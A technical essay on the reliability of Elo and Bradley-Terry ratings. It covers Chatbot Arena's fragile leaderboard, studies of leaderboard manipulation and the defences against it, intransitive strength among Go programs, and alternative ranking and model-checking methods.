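New votes correct for luck, provided they outnumber the old ones. If the fit includes 2,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 from after it, about half of the excess score due to luck remains. New votes do not remove an advantage from tuning a model to voters' tastes, because voters actually prefer that variant.

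Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the publicly available version of the model and promised to update its policies.

### How few votes decide first place?

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They could not try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores and removed the most influential votes. They then refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

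| Data | Judges | Comparisons | Removals that changed the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | Users | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Search Arena | Users | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were upsets in which one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it ahead of another version of GPT-4. Unexpected results change the scores most, as they do in Elo's update.

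Much of this fragility comes from a near tie at the top. If a model has 4,000 votes against equal opponents, luck alone typically changes its number of wins by about 32, so a lead that depends on two votes is far too small to show which model is better. The basketball result shows that the problem is not specific to language models. MT-Bench was more robust, perhaps because it used experts and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, so close rivals at the top were less likely.

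*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) extended the analysis to votes that are added or reversed. On the same 57,477 votes, reversing three or adding nine changed the leader. The paper's method changed the leader by removing five votes, whereas Huang and colleagues had done so by removing two. Both methods are approximate, so each removal count is only an upper bound on the number needed.

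Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which a model had to overtake its neighbour by more than the confidence intervals. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, it took the removal of 19 votes instead of two. That is still a tiny share of the total, so confidence intervals give limited protection against changes chosen for their effect on the ranking.

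The ranking as a whole was much more stable. Thirty carefully chosen reversals changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, and random changes had almost no effect. Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and its 6.2% of the votes, 28 others changed rank, one by 10 places. If the Bradley-Terry equation were exact, deleting a competitor would lose information but not favour any of the remaining models.

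### Deliberate manipulation

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three ways a dishonest participant could manipulate rankings, using a public set of about 100,000 recorded Arena votes: voting insincerely, choosing prompts that favour one model, and entering extra models that change how the others compare. Each could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places out of 55, and a combination raised one model by 45. The largest gains required manipulated votes or prompts equal to about 10% of the data. They did not try to change the live rankings.

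Counting the places a model moved exaggerates some of these effects. Models just below a cluster of slightly stronger rivals were the easiest to move, because a small gain in score carried them past many others. The amount of manipulation needed also grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so the same change there should take about 50 times as much manipulation as in the test data. Its smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the test data and are easier to manipulate.

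Leaderboard operators can require verified accounts, which makes it harder to cast many insincere votes, and can look for voters whose choices always help the same model. Grouping similar prompts and weighting the groups equally limits the effect of a flood of prompts on one topic. Limiting near-identical entries makes it harder to manipulate the rankings by adding models. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this weighting, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

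## What happens to ratings when strength is cyclic or does not add up?

Suppose three agents play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. In a round-robin, each agent always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so it wins half its games. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair. Three agents that moved at random would get the same scores. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that ratings have no predictive power in such a game, even though the winner of every match is certain.

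Contests between learned agents can also mix general skill with effects specific to one matchup. Ratings still have some predictive value in that case, but they also depend on factors unrelated to the agents, such as who happened to play whom.

### The same agents on different schedules

Suppose A beats B 15–5, B beats C 15–5, and A and C split their 20 games evenly. A has 25 wins, B has 20 and C has 15, and the best-fitting ratings put A 60 points above B and B 60 points above C. These ratings imply that A has a 58% chance of beating B and a 67% chance of beating C, but A won 75% of its games against B and 50% against C.

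If the organiser leaves out one of the three pairings, the ratings change. The table fixes B at 1500 points.

| Pairs that play | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 1560 | 1500 | 1440 |
| A–B and B–C | 1691 | 1500 | 1309 |
| A–B and A–C | 1691 | 1500 | 1691 |
| B–C and A–C | 1309 | 1500 | 1309 |

The win rates are the same in every row, yet A's rating varies by 382 points. In the last row, A is rated 191 points below B, an agent it would beat three times out of four. The ratings in each of the last three rows fit the games on that schedule perfectly, so the organiser could not detect the problem from the recorded results.

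Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever log-odds do not add up, at least two schedules lead to different ratings. Their proof uses schedules without loops, where exactly one chain of opponents connects any two agents and the rating gap between them is the sum of the log-odds along that chain. If log-odds do not add up, some pair of agents can be connected by two chains with different sums, so the pair's rating gap depends on which chain the schedule contains. Here the chain from A through B to C adds up to 382 points, while the direct link from A to C gives zero.

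Mixed schedules give values in between. If A and C play 200 games instead of 20 and still split them evenly, the gap between A and B shrinks from 60 points to 8. When log-odds add up, the schedule affects only the precision of the ratings.

Hamilton and colleagues also prove that if the games connect all the agents, each schedule has exactly one set of ratings at which Elo's expected update is zero for every agent. So even when strength is cyclic, the ratings still fluctuate around that set.

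Many systems use current ratings to choose the next match, so the ratings and the schedule affect each other. According to Hamilton and colleagues, this feedback is why adaptive matching can stop ratings from converging. The effect of the schedule on ratings also explains why Game Arena's three leading models lost points when a simulation entered them again.

### Misranking without a cycle

Ratings can put agents in the wrong order even when a correct order exists. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. The order A, B, C agrees with all three results. But if each pair plays 100 games, A wins 102 in total, B wins 148 and C wins 50. Elo ratings fitted to these results put B 120 points above A and predict that B beats A 67% of the time, when B actually wins 49%. B's rating is high because it beats C so often, and its narrow losses to A barely reduce it.

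Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) describe a family of such games in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Each has three agents: A beats B and C with probability g, and B beats C with probability d. Because a round-robin fit ranks agents by total wins, B ranks above A whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. If g is 51%, this happens when B beats C more than 53% of the time. If g is two thirds or more, B cannot rank above A for any value of d.

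Strong stochastic transitivity rules out this kind of error in a round-robin. In the example, it would require A to beat C at least 99% of the time. If A beats B at least half the time, the condition implies that A does at least as well as B against every other agent, so A has at least as many expected wins and at least as high a rating. A slightly weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, requires only that A beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates. It doesn't prevent the error, because the 51–51–99 example satisfies it.

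Even when strong transitivity holds, an uneven schedule can make ratings rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats D 55% of the time each, A beats C 60% of the time, B beats D 95% of the time and A beats D 96% of the time. These rates satisfy strong transitivity. If the only games are A against C, C against D and B against D, the ratings put B 406 points above A, because B's rating is raised by its wins over D, which A never plays.

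### Adding copies of an agent

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with a milder version of rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three have equal ratings. If a second copy of C is added, the best-fitting ratings put B 72 points above the two copies and A 72 points below them (Balduzzi and colleagues report 63 points). B then leads A by 144 points, even though A still beats B 90% of the time.

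Adding a copy of C affects the ratings of A and B as if every other agent played C twice as often, because games between the two copies give no information about the other agents. B's rating rises because it beats C, and A's falls because it loses to C.

Adding copies of an agent also distorts ratings in games without cycles. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, and B beats C 52% of the time. With one of each agent, ratings fitted to a round-robin give A a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the many close games against B outweigh the one lopsided match between A and C.

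Near-copies are common. A company may enter several versions of one language model on a leaderboard, and the tests with extra entries on recorded Arena votes showed that this can change the order of its competitors. Population-based training, in which a program trains many variants of an agent and keeps the best ones, also produces near-copies regularly. If Elo ratings decide which variants survive, an agent can survive because the population happens to contain many opponents it beats.

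### Splitting log-odds into ratings and cycles

Combinatorial Hodge theory, which studies flows on networks, offers a way to measure the part of a set of results that ratings can express. It splits any complete table of log-odds into rating differences and a cyclic remainder.

Each agent's rating is the average of its log-odds against all the agents, counting zero for the agent against itself. The cyclic part is what remains of each pair's log-odds after subtracting the difference between their ratings. In the example where A and C were level, A's rating is (0 + 1.10 + 0)/3, or 0.37, B's is 0, and C's is −0.37.

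| Pair | Log-odds | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| C over A | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 |

The last column describes a pure game of rock-paper-scissors in which each agent beats the next 68% of the time. A and C are evenly matched because A's higher rating exactly offsets its disadvantage in that cycle.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. Here the cyclic part makes up two thirds of that sum. The rating part puts neighbouring agents 64 Elo points apart, compared with 60 in the maximum-likelihood fit, because the rating part comes from averaging log-odds while the maximum-likelihood fit matches numbers of wins.

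With n agents, the cyclic part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 free parameters, and a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly only if all of them are zero.

The name "cyclic part" is slightly misleading, because this part can be large even when there is no cycle of wins. In the 51–51–99 example it is 1.53 for every pair, more than twice the value in the table, although the order A, B, C is consistent with all three results. The rating part also puts B above A in that example, so the split measures how far additivity fails but does not correct the ranking.

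Hamilton and colleagues turn the split into a single measure of intransitivity. They add 1 to the size of each part and divide the cyclic result by the rating result, so a ratio above 1 means the cyclic part is larger. The example in the table has a ratio of 1.23. In their simulations of rock-paper-scissors, the measure took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle near its true value, though it gave a rough indication much sooner. It also needs a win rate for every pair, and a 20–0 result gives infinite log-odds. The measure is therefore hardest to use on sparse records, where schedule dependence distorts ratings most. Elo ratings are popular largely because they need neither that many games per pair nor results for every pair.

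### Cycles among Go programs

Published results for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contain a cycle. A version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network, which proposes moves. The policy version won every game against another program, Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, including these three, and the ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

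A more extreme cycle came from a deliberate attack on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost easily to human amateurs, who are far weaker than KataGo. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

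The attacking program's rating would depend almost entirely on its opponents. It would be about 600 points above KataGo, a superhuman program, if we counted only its games against KataGo, but below amateurs if we counted its games against them.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: this one, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. KataGo's high rating fairly summarised its results against ordinary opponents, but did not guarantee any minimum performance against an opponent trained to beat it.

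### Judges whose preferences form cycles

Cycles can also come from the judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges each competitor's answers against those of one baseline model. They found that the judges' preferences were not transitive and the ranking changed with the choice of baseline.

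A test with one baseline is a schedule without loops, like those in the proof by Hamilton and colleagues. Each competitor's rating is its log-odds against the baseline, so any quirk in that matchup directly affects the ranking. Xu and colleagues instead had all the models play each other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The round-robin averages each model's results over many opponents, but it doesn't make the judge consistent. It also takes many more comparisons, so they proposed a tournament that needs fewer by pairing models with similar records.

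Pooled votes can form a cycle even when each voter is consistent, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose one user ranks three chatbots A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three users then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### Giving each agent more than one number

Giving each agent several skills and comparing weighted sums of them still can't represent cyclic or non-additive strength. With fixed weights, each sum is a single number, so the difference between agents A and C always equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. To represent these cases, the formula has to let one agent's skills interact with its opponent's.

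Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, does this by giving each agent a rating r and a position (x, y) in a plane:

log-odds that i beats j = r(i) − r(j) + x(i)·y(j) − y(i)·x(j)

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the extra term, as it must for log-odds. If the agents lie on a circle around the origin, the term favours i when j is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i. Three agents spaced a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle. In the example where A and C were level, ratings of 0.37, 0 and −0.37 and positions on a circle of radius 0.92 reproduce all three results exactly.

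More planes can capture more complicated cycles, but each plane adds two numbers per agent. Finding an agent's position also requires results against varied opponents, since games against a single opponent can't separate its rating from its position. The positions aren't ordered from better to worse, so a ranking has to use r alone. Lanctot and colleagues point out that one can still manipulate multidimensional Elo by adding copies of an agent. However, multidimensional Elo identified the right winner in all three matches of the AlphaGo cycle.

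Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating in their disc decomposition. Each agent gets two numbers, u and v:

log-odds that i beats j = u(i)·v(j) − v(i)·u(j)

If v is 1 for every agent, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If every v is positive, the right-hand side equals

v(i)·v(j)·(q(i) − q(j)), where q = u/v

The agent with the higher q wins more often, so q ranks the agents. Bertrand and colleagues call v an agent's consistency. A low v brings all of an agent's games closer to even, so v works like a rationality parameter that varies from pair to pair.

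If A, B and C in the 51–51–99 example have q values of 4.6, 2.3 and 0 and v values of 0.0087, 2 and 1, the formula reproduces all three win rates and ranks A first. A's v is tiny because its games are almost coin flips against either opponent. But with only three agents, two numbers per agent can reproduce any win rates strictly between 0 and 100%, so a perfect fit is informative only with more agents.

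Bertrand and colleagues prove that one such pair of numbers per agent describes a game that is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, apart from borderline cases. The game is cyclic when the agents' points (u, v) surround the origin and transitive when they all lie on one side of a line through the origin. Adding pairs allows mixtures of the two, but at most one pair in the decomposition can be transitive.

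They applied the method to more than 4.7 million games between strong chess players on Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II. When they kept only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the main component was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive even when they required more than 200 games per pair, so the chess data support the title's claim about real-world games better than the StarCraft data do. These filters also leave out most of the players. With the extra number per player, the model overfitted the StarCraft data until they added a penalty that pulled v towards 1.

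### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent would not change the scores. The method uses a game in which two players each pick an agent, or a set of probabilities for picking agents. A player's payoff is the log-odds that its agent beats the other player's. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a mixture of agents that no single agent beats on average. If there are several, the method takes the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probability most evenly. Each agent's score is its average log-odds against that mixture.

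In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture gives each agent a weight of one third, and all scores are zero. Adding a second copy of one agent splits that agent's third between the two copies and changes no scores. If log-odds add up, the mixture puts all its weight on the strongest agent, and every other agent's score is its log-odds of beating that agent.

The drawback of this method is that a small change in results can make the scores jump. In the example where A and C each won 10 of their 20 games, the equilibrium gives half the weight to A, half to C and none to B. All three agents score zero, although A won 25 games in total and C won 15. If A had won one more of its games against C, A would beat both opponents and take all the weight. B would then be 191 points behind A, and C only 35 behind, even though B beat C 15–5. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump, and guarantee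 only that a slightly wrong table of results gives a mixture that is hard to beat by a wide margin.

Nash averaging can also weight the tasks in a benchmark. One player picks agents and the other picks the tasks on which those agents do worst. Lanctot and colleagues ran it on eight reinforcement-learning agents tested on 54 Atari games. The equilibrium put all its weight on four of the games and left four agents tied for first place. When they added a random player and human scores, the weight moved to a different set of four games, with only Breakout in both sets. A benchmark designer may have good reasons to care about the other 50 games, but the method can't account for those reasons.

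### Ranking by who beats whom

Voting theory offers methods that need no scores. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, then combine the rankings with a voting rule, so scores on different tasks do not need a common scale.

An agent that beats every other agent in more than half of their comparisons is a Condorcet winner. Elo can fail to rank such an agent first. In one example, five events rank three agents, and C is the Condorcet winner because it finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three. But A finishes ahead of B in four events and ahead of C in two, so A and C both have six wins and get the same Elo rating.

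Several voting rules always put a Condorcet winner first, and some, such as ranked pairs and the Schulze method, also ignore copies. But these two lack population consistency, which requires that if two separate sets of tasks produce the same winner, the combined set does too. No rule that always names a definite winner can have this property and also always put a Condorcet winner first. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which has all three properties because it returns probabilities instead of a definite winner. This rule resembles Nash averaging, but its payoffs are vote margins, and the evaluator still decides how much each task counts.

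None of these rules predicts how often one agent will beat another. A task on which A is slightly better than B counts as much as one on which A is far better. When no Condorcet winner exists, different rules can rank different agents first.

Soft Condorcet Optimization keeps one number per agent but changes what the fit rewards. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*. The method looks for ratings θ that minimise

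sum of N(a,b) / (1 + exp((θ(a) − θ(b))/τ)) over all ordered pairs a, b

where N(a,b) is the number of comparisons that a won against b, and τ sets how sharply the curve bends. A comparison costs almost nothing if the winner has a much higher rating than the loser, and almost 1 if it has a much lower one. The sum is therefore a smoothed count of the comparisons that the ranking gets wrong. In a Bradley-Terry fit, by contrast, the penalty for a wrong prediction grows without limit as the rating gap widens.

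Suppose two tasks rank three agents in the order A, B, C and three tasks rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner. A Bradley-Terry fit puts A first because A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C wins 6. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts C first. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the minimum of its loss always gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating allowed, so the method would also put A first in the 51–51–99 example.

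The better answer depends on the purpose. C comes last on two of the five tasks and A never does, so someone who needs a dependable agent might well prefer A.

The loss function can have several local minima, so the usual fitting method may miss the best one. On 12,680 sets of rankings from a public archive, gradient descent ranked the Condorcet winner first, when one existed, in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of cases with more. The ratings also give only an order, and the size of the gaps between them no longer has meaning, so a user loses the win probabilities that are the main reason to fit a Bradley-Terry model.

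Soft Condorcet Optimization predicted the order of finish in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, slightly better than Elo did. The data covered 31,049 games among 52,958 people. Of the 21 pairs of players in a game, Soft Condorcet Optimization got an average of 8.10 wrong, compared with 8.34 for Elo. The 8.10 figure comes from the best point during fitting, before the error on new games began to rise again, so an ordinary user might not reach it.

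### Estimating the cyclic part with its uncertainty

A statistician can estimate the cyclic part instead of working around it. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) write each pair's log-odds as a difference in ratings plus a cyclic term, with an optional term for the effect of known facts about the pair. A prior pulls the cyclic terms strongly towards zero but lets a few stay large if the data support it. If the results are nearly additive, the fit is therefore much like that of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

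One test of the cyclic model used simulated contests among ten competitors, with 20 games per pair. The model's 95% intervals for the log-odds contained the true value 93% of the time. Intervals from an ordinary Bayesian Bradley-Terry model contained it only 36% of the time, because they don't allow for error in the model's formula. The cyclic model's intervals were also more than twice as wide. The test favoured the cyclic model because the simulated data came from it.

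The model also gives the probability that a consistent order exists at all. If the evidence for one is weak, the model can rank groups of competitors without ranking the members of each group. It can also produce a graph with an arrow for each pair whose winner is clear, and those arrows may form a cycle.

Okahara and colleagues have so far applied the model only to animals. In 10,693 recorded fights among ten canaries, males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates. Under the model, the probability of a consistent order was essentially zero. At its strictest setting, the model gave no ranking of the birds, but it still identified individual cycles. In one, a female beat her mate, he beat another male, and that male beat her. The sex of the birds and who was mated to whom explained about a third of the cyclic part. For learned agents, facts about training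 or search method might similarly explain some of the cyclic part, though nobody would know in advance which ones matter.

The computation this method needs grows quickly with the number of competitors. Ten competitors have 36 cyclic numbers and a hundred have 4,851, and each step of the fitting procedure has to factorise a matrix with that many rows. If two competitors have never met, the results contain no direct information about their cyclic term, so its estimate has to come from the prior and any known facts about the pair. An ordinary rating assumes the term is zero, and so gives a confident prediction for the same pair.

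## How can the model be tested, and why does Elo often predict well after failing the test?

A Bradley-Terry fit produces scores whether or not log-odds are additive, so an evaluator can't detect a bad fit from the scores alone and has to compare the model's predictions with results. There are several ways to do this, and a model can pass one check and fail another.

### Order, probabilities and fit

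The weakest test is whether the model correctly predicts which option in a pair will be chosen more often. Brown and Young ran this test on held-out pairs for their maze agents. In 89.73% of those pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence of a consistent order, but it doesn't measure the size of each preference. If an agent picks the cross 51% of the time and the model predicts 99%, the prediction counts as correct. Even a perfect model would miss some pairs. If the true split is 52–48, the favoured object is picked more often in only about 62% of 100-episode samples. Simulating results from the fitted probabilities estimates the accuracy a correct model would reach.

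Log loss tests the predicted probabilities themselves. For each game, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. If A beats B 75% of the time, the average log loss is 0.562 for a model that gives A a 75% chance, 0.655 for one that gives A 90%, and 0.693 for one that gives A 50%. Log loss therefore distinguishes the 75% and 90% predictions, although both favour A. Because even the true probability has an average log loss of 0.562, a model's log loss must be compared with a benchmark.

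Calibration is easier to interpret. The check takes all the games in which the model gave the favourite about a 70% chance and tests whether the favourites won about 70% of them. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, the equal ratings of the rock-paper-scissors agents give each agent a 50% chance in every match, which is perfectly calibrated even though every result is certain.

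A likelihood-ratio test compares the Bradley-Terry model with a richer model that contains it. The broadest alternative gives every pair its own win probability. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, twice the gain in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters. With three agents, the broadest alternative has one extra parameter, and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

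If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 15–5, the results are not additive, but the test statistic is only 1.5 (p = 0.22), so the test does not reject the model. With the same win rates over 100 games per pair, the statistic is 7.6 (p = 0.006). Passing the test on a small data set is therefore weak evidence that the model is right. The test also needs several expected wins and losses in every pair, so it can't be used when most pairs have never played each other.

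### The noise floor

Observed frequencies differ from true probabilities by chance, so even a correct model never matches them exactly. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = sum of q(k)·ln(q(k)/p(k)) over all outcomes k

where q(k) is the observed frequency of an outcome and p(k) is the model's probability for it. With N trials, 2N·D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of possible outcomes. The mean of that distribution is K − 1, so a correct model has an average divergence of about

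(K − 1) / (2N)

For Brown and Young's agents, with 100 episodes per pair and three outcomes (one object, the other or neither), the floor is about 0.01. It is lower when an outcome almost never happens, because the chi-square approximation then fails. It is also slightly lower when the evaluator fits the scores to the same data. For example, with 24 objects (276 pairs) and two outcomes, fitting 23 free scores lowers the average from 0.0050 to about 0.0046.

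This noise can hide a substantial error in a single pair. Predicting 70% when the true rate is 75% adds a divergence of only 0.006, about as much as chance produces in 100 two-outcome trials. Averaging over 276 pairs makes an error of that size easy to detect, because chance then moves the average by only about 0.0004.

Noise also affects the benchmark. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, compared Bradley-Terry predictions with each pair's raw win rate on held-out comparisons. Their data covered 20 language models answering 80 questions in eight categories, with each question in its original wording and four paraphrases. They used this comparison and three measures of fit as four checks, and considered the Bradley-Terry model likely misspecified for a category if at least two checks raised a warning. With GPT-5 as the judge,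 two categories had at least two warnings and two more had one. With a smaller judge model, no category had more than one warning, and three had one.

On average, the Bradley-Terry model predicted slightly better than the raw win rates, but this does not show that the equation is right. With 25 comparisons per pair, noise in the raw win rates adds about 0.02 to their log loss, so a model whose own error adds nearly that much could still predict better.

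Huang, Sun and Yang also removed the question wordings that produced the most cycles. After that, no category counted as likely misspecified, and the distance between the GPT-5 rankings and Arena's fell from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 1 means the reverse order. But removing inconsistent results makes a consistency test easier to pass, so the second set of checks is weak evidence about the original data.

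### Testing eight sets of results

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model on seven kinds of games and on votes from Chatbot Arena. They split each data set at random into two halves and fitted ratings to one half. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with new scores to the other half, first alone and then with the two players' first-half ratings as two extra features for each game. If the model holds, the new scores already contain everything that affects the result, so the old ratings can add only noise. Twice the gain in log-likelihood should then average about 2, or 2.5 after a correction for the large number of scores.

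| Data | Competitors | Games per competitor | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju (a board game) | 5,000 | 50 | 150 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chess | 185,000 | 125 | 2,020 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 37 | below 10⁻⁴ |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 142 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 776 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Go | 426,000 | 60 | 193,411 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 73 | 0.001 |
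| Hearthstone (types of card deck) | 27 | 4,626 | 49 | below 10⁻⁴ |

The test rejected the Bradley-Terry model in all eight data sets, but some of these rejections are more convincing than others. For Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone, the old ratings did not help, so Tang and colleagues used features from a model with two numbers per competitor, which can represent cycles. Those two rejections are direct evidence that log-odds do not add up. (The Arena figures are inconsistent, since a statistic of 73 would give a p-value near 10⁻¹³ and a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a statistic of about 17. Either would reject the model.)

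The other six rejections rest on features that should not improve the predictions, whatever the true win rates are. The free scores absorb any effect of the difference between two old ratings, which leaves only their sum. Tang and colleagues also swapped the order of the players at random to remove any first-move advantage, so a high sum does not favour either player. When they used the same features on data generated from win rates that violate the model, the test failed to reject it. The huge figures for chess and Go may therefore have another cause, such as a fitting program that stopped before it reached the best scores.

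Tang and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. Its features are the players' Elo ratings just before each game, which change over time, so fixed scores cannot absorb them. With a step size equivalent to a K of about 14, the test rejected the model in all eight data sets with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The test statistics were 27,908 for chess, 117,318 for Go and 819 for Chatbot Arena. With a K of about 1.7, the test did not reject the model for Renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12).

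This test mainly detects changes in strength, which are expected in human players. The Hearthstone result looks like an artefact. Its statistic of 82,005 is close to 86,600, the maximum any model could reach on 62,453 games, so the results could probably be predicted from the order of games in the file.

With enough data, a test can produce a tiny p-value for deviations too small to matter to anyone choosing a model. The Arena test used about 747,000 votes, so its statistic of 73 means that the extra features improved log loss by only 0.00005 per vote.

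### Why a wrong model can predict well

Tang and colleagues also used several methods to predict each game from the games before it. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill use one number for a player's strength. The vector method, a form of multidimensional Elo, gives each player eight numbers. The last method uses no ratings, only the past results between the two players, with five virtual wins added for each side. Lower losses are better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.6931.

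| Data | Elo | Better of Glicko and TrueSkill | Vector | Pair records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Chess | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | — |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 0.6730 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Go | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | — |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
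| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

A method with a single strength per player came first in seven of the eight data sets. The vector method beat plain Elo in chess, Go and Hearthstone. In Hearthstone, both richer methods beat all three simple ones. The vector method improved on coin-flip predictions there by 0.0084, about two and a half times Elo's improvement of 0.0033.

Tang and colleagues explain this pattern through regret, which is the total loss of the predictions made along the way minus the total loss of the best fixed ratings, chosen after the last game. So

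total loss = loss of the best fixed ratings + regret

The first term contains the error from using the wrong equation. The second is the extra error from having to learn the ratings during play. Elo's update is a step of gradient descent on a convex loss, and a standard theorem guarantees that its average regret shrinks towards zero if the steps get smaller at a suitable rate. The guarantee holds for any sequence of games, even if skills change or the equation is wrong. The vector method has no such guarantee because its loss isn't convex.

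The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With the constants that Tang and colleagues give, average regret is at most about 30 divided by the square root of the number of games per competitor. For chess, this bound is 2.7, about four times the loss from predicting 50% every time. The guarantee also requires the step size to shrink, as it did in Tang and colleagues' work, whereas chess organisations keep their step size, K, constant. In a simple simulation by Angelopoulos and colleagues, gradient descent with a constant step size removed the average bias, but average regret did not vanish.

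The amount of data matters because each free parameter in a batch fit adds about 1/(2T) to the loss per game, where T is the total number of games. With 27 decks and 62,453 games, the 26 free Bradley-Terry scores add 0.0002, while separate probabilities for all 351 pairs add 0.0028. Suppose the Bradley-Terry equation is wrong by enough to add another 0.005. The pair probabilities then predict better, with an excess loss of 0.0028 against 0.0052 for Bradley-Terry. With a tenth of the games, they predict worse, at 0.028 against 0.007.

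Tang and colleagues support this account with simulations of 100,000 games, generated from win rates that had a consistent order but did not satisfy the Bradley-Terry equation. With 1,000 players, Elo did well because the richer methods had too few games per player to learn from. With 100 players, richer methods could outperform it. When strengths changed over time and players met opponents of similar rating, Elo still predicted reasonably well, while the vector method became much worse.

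The same change appeared in real data. When Tang and colleagues kept only 480 very active Go players, with about 2,150 games each, the vector method finished with a lower loss than Elo. Chatbot Arena is an exception among the dense data sets. Even with 23,157 votes per model, the best vector fit in hindsight was hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit, so the data had almost no structure that required the vector method's extra numbers.

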